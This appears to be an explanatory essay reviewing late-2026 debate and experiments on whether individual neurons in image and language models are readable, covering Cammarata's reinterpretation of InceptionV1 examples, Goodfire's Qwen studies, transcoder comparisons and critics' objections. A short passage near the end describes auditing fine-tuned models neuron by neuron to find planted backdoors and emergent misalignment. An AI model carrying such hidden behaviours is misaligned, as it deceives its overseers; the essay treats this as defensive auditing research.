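If SAEs help auditors so little, researchers could read the model's own neurons instead. Much of the field gave up on reading neurons in the early 2020s, partly because of two examples from an image model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped publish both examples, argued that he and his colleagues had misread them. By the end of November several groups had published experiments that bear on his argument.

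### Cats, cars and dogs

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) was mostly optimistic that single neurons are readable. It argued that networks consist of understandable features, such as detectors for curves, floppy ears and wheels, and that even a mysterious neuron usually turns out to be doing something natural. But it also described exceptions in InceptionV1, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

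The other example was a circuit in InceptionV1, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. *Zoom In* used this example to introduce superposition. Cammarata now writes that it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, so it is evidence that such circuits can occur but not of how common they are.

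Cammarata now thinks the circuit shows ordinary generalisation. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination. He reports that none does, which anyone with the weights can check. He also knows of no second published circuit with the same shape, but this is weaker evidence unless someone has searched for one systematically.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata now believes the neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither, such as a chevron on a road sign, and it should respond less to a cat's face if someone edits out the V. Testing these predictions matters because almost any two pictures have something in common, so a shared shape is easy to propose after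 the fact.

He also retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, but he says 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are interpretable after retraining. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks make single neurons respond to unrelated things when they have too few neurons, this should have happened most in the smallest versions. Instead, he reports, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is better evidence than either rereading, because the result could have contradicted him.

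Even when a neuron is readable, other features may still be hidden elsewhere in the model. When Anthropic replaced the nonlinear function in a model's neurons with one called SoLU, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* notes that the change may have made some of the remaining features even harder to find. Readability may also differ between networks. For AlexNet, an older image model, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

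### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He puts the share of neuron poles with a single main job at about 90%, though many of these also have minor offshoots on related topics. He thinks a further 7% do two related things, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in recent models calculate two weighted sums of their input, g and u, and multiply them after passing g through a function called SiLU:

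a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. A strong activation therefore usually needs a large positive g, and its sign comes from u. If g is 4 and u is 3, the neuron adds about 12 times its output vector to the residual stream. If u is −3, the neuron subtracts the same amount. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, calculate that a neuron's positive and negative poles respond to input directions that are almost at right angles, so there is little reason to expect both poles to respond to the same topic.

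Counting poles is sensible, because a researcher can always see the sign. But it makes neurons seem more readable than they are. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at both poles, and many of those would have unrelated jobs when positive and when negative.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on what the auditor decides to count. Weak activations make the biggest difference. One neuron's strong activations are about Donald Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another neuron's strong activations are all about the Titanic, but its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor who includes them has to decide whether steam engines are a second topic.

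He calls this pattern "recursive generalisation". A neuron starts with one meaning and grows offshoots during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea explains a lot, but an auditor who knows it can describe almost any second meaning as an offshoot. To guard against this, an auditor could count a second meaning as an offshoot only if training checkpoints show it growing out of the first.

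### Choosing the neurons, the texts and the judge

Cammarata calls the audits of Qwen3-32B preliminary. In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, he puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% for strong activations, though he says the samples were relatively small. If 97 of 100 poles passed, the true share would probably be between 92% and 99%, but only if the poles were chosen at random. He also took on a harder case with the image model, following the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original, and reports that these had grown into neighbouring topics too.

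The judge matters at least as much as the sample. In OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which Cammarata started, about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In Anthropic's blind ratings the same year, the median neuron scored zero. Comparing these figures with the 35%, the 60% and the 90% doesn't establish steady progress, because the models, the judges and the standards all changed between them. Some of the difference surely comes from better tools. Cammarata writes that many of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", and that his tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. The rest could come from a more lenient judge, and Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the answer.

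The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which documents Goodfire used, because interpretability is meant to explain behaviour that nobody expected. The critic proposes trying the same methods on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The critic also suggests testing whether a description of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, a comparison that other interpretability tools have failed.

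### How much the weak activations matter

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published on November 10, 2026, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router picks a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts, to process each token. The researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the weak activations affect the loss so little, a label that ignores them leaves out less of importance than it seems to.

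However, a small rise in average loss can hide a large rise on a few tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose it averages 2, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its former probability. Anyone worried about rare behaviour would want to see the loss on the relevant texts separately.

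A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire had kept all of the model's shared expert, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router picks. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together instead, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

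The group also repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed went up:

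| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token. Explaining one narrow behaviour may require far fewer labels, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. But even if every label is right, the work of understanding a whole model by reading its neurons grows with the size of the model.

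In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked very selective on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

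None of these measurements shows what the weak activations are about. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by measuring how well a judge can tell one unit's example texts from another's. When the examples came only from the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the features of transcoders, the SAE-like networks used to build attribution graphs. When the examples came from the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores did. So the older observation that neurons are polysemantic and the newer one that they are readable can both be right about different parts of the range.

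### Neurons compared with random directions

Because random directions in BERT had looked as coherent as neurons, Tigges and colleagues ran random-direction baselines alongside their analysis of what neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead asked whether a method free to choose any direction would choose the neurons.

They compared the features of 13 public transcoders, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with the neurons in the same layers. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

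The transcoder's training to imitate a block made of neurons doesn't fully explain why it rediscovers some of them. Early layers consist of neurons too, but in Gemma 3 4B hardly any early activations came from neuron features, so something about the later neurons makes them better units. The neuron features were also active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, as one would expect if the transcoder keeps a neuron's strong activations and drops the weak ones.

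Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features reappear reliably when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start, but their counts only partly support this. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million, only 10,500 of 22,000 were, and the other 11,500 or so didn't match a single neuron closely enough to count as neuron features. A neuron feature is still far more likely to reappear than any other.

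Neurons also miss specific phrases. The researchers sampled 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in the feature's strongest example. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. The best neurons still separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.988 out of 1 on average, so a neuron could detect a phrase well without representing it. In a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

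### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges and colleagues avoid some of the argument about what counts as one job by comparing circuits instead of topics. They trace which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later ones its output affected, then cluster these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Researchers still have to decide how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes, but that decision doesn't depend on whether two texts seem alike to a reader. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

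Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways. In the easiest test, a model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active on a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Comparisons with random text barely test near misses, and this accuracy still allows many false alarms. Suppose the error rate is 5% in both directions and the neuron is active on one passage in 1,000. Among 1,000 passages, the model would wrongly flag about 50 and probably flag the active one too, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would actually activate the neuron.

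The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron, had a model guess its activation at each token from the description, and put the guesses back into the network. Even the best possible guesses would not undo all the damage from ablation, so the researchers reported the share of the recoverable damage that was undone. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that is recoverable, a simulation that recovers 0.058 scores 73%, which is what they report for strong activations. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure penalizes an error only to the extent that it changes the network's output.

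In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write new texts, and these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be unlikely if the descriptions merely summarised accidental similarities among the top examples. However, the test doesn't show what else activates a neuron, so the cat-and-car neuron would presumably have passed with the label "cat".

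Goodfire has put its results online as a neuron atlas, so others can browse them and look for the failures.

### The neuron that writes "John"

Shone and Dunlap published two posts on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on November 23, 2026 about what neurons add to the output. One neuron they describe promotes "John" for both a password cracker and the fourth Gospel, which its automated label missed. Its strong activations are all negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. A researcher who looked up the tokens that the vector itself promotes would have read the neuron's effect backwards.

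Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 2% to 4% measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to several unrelated topics but contributes the same concept to all of them, so it would fail a test based on its inputs and pass one based on its output.

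They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. This is encouraging for reading how a model recalls a fact, but it suggests that switching off one neuron usually won't remove the fact.

In the other post, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons as tools for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For auditing, they compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. The neurons exist in both models, whereas an SAE trained on the original may describe the fine-tuned one badly. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment,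 and they also built methods that find such behaviours from the weights. But researchers had planted the behaviours, and an outside auditor may not have the original model.

### The critics, and what remains a hunch

The essay drew objections within days. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Chris Potts called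 the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

Hilton's percentage is about how much of a model's working anyone can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many of its parts have a single theme, so the two are compatible. Knowing that a neuron stands for Colorado doesn't explain how it combines with thousands of others to produce a lie. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The recurring features that match no single neuron suggest that combinations matter to some extent.

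Potts was speaking before the November results, and "hunch" no longer describes the whole essay fairly. Researchers have now tested the claim that a neuron's strong activations account for most of its effect. It held up in Goodfire's model, though less strongly once others counted the shared expert. Goodfire has also tested whether short descriptions predict strong activations, but only in one model and with its own agents. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but the companion paper's measurements don't cover those models.

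His explanation of why neurons once looked tangled is much less secure for language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from superposition, which is only one possible cause. Evidence that most neurons respond to one thing counts against the observation, but it doesn't rule out that the network also stores other features, such as two-word phrases, in combinations of neurons. The broader hope that researchers can now understand models by studying their neurons directly is a forecast.

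The 90% figure is still an estimate, which the inneratom-ai group says it will test next in a labelling study. To be convincing, the study would need to draw poles at random from every layer, mix in random directions without telling the judges which are which, and state beforehand how weak an activation can be and still count. It would also need a rule for offshoots that someone other than Cammarata could apply to the Titanic neuron and get the same answer.
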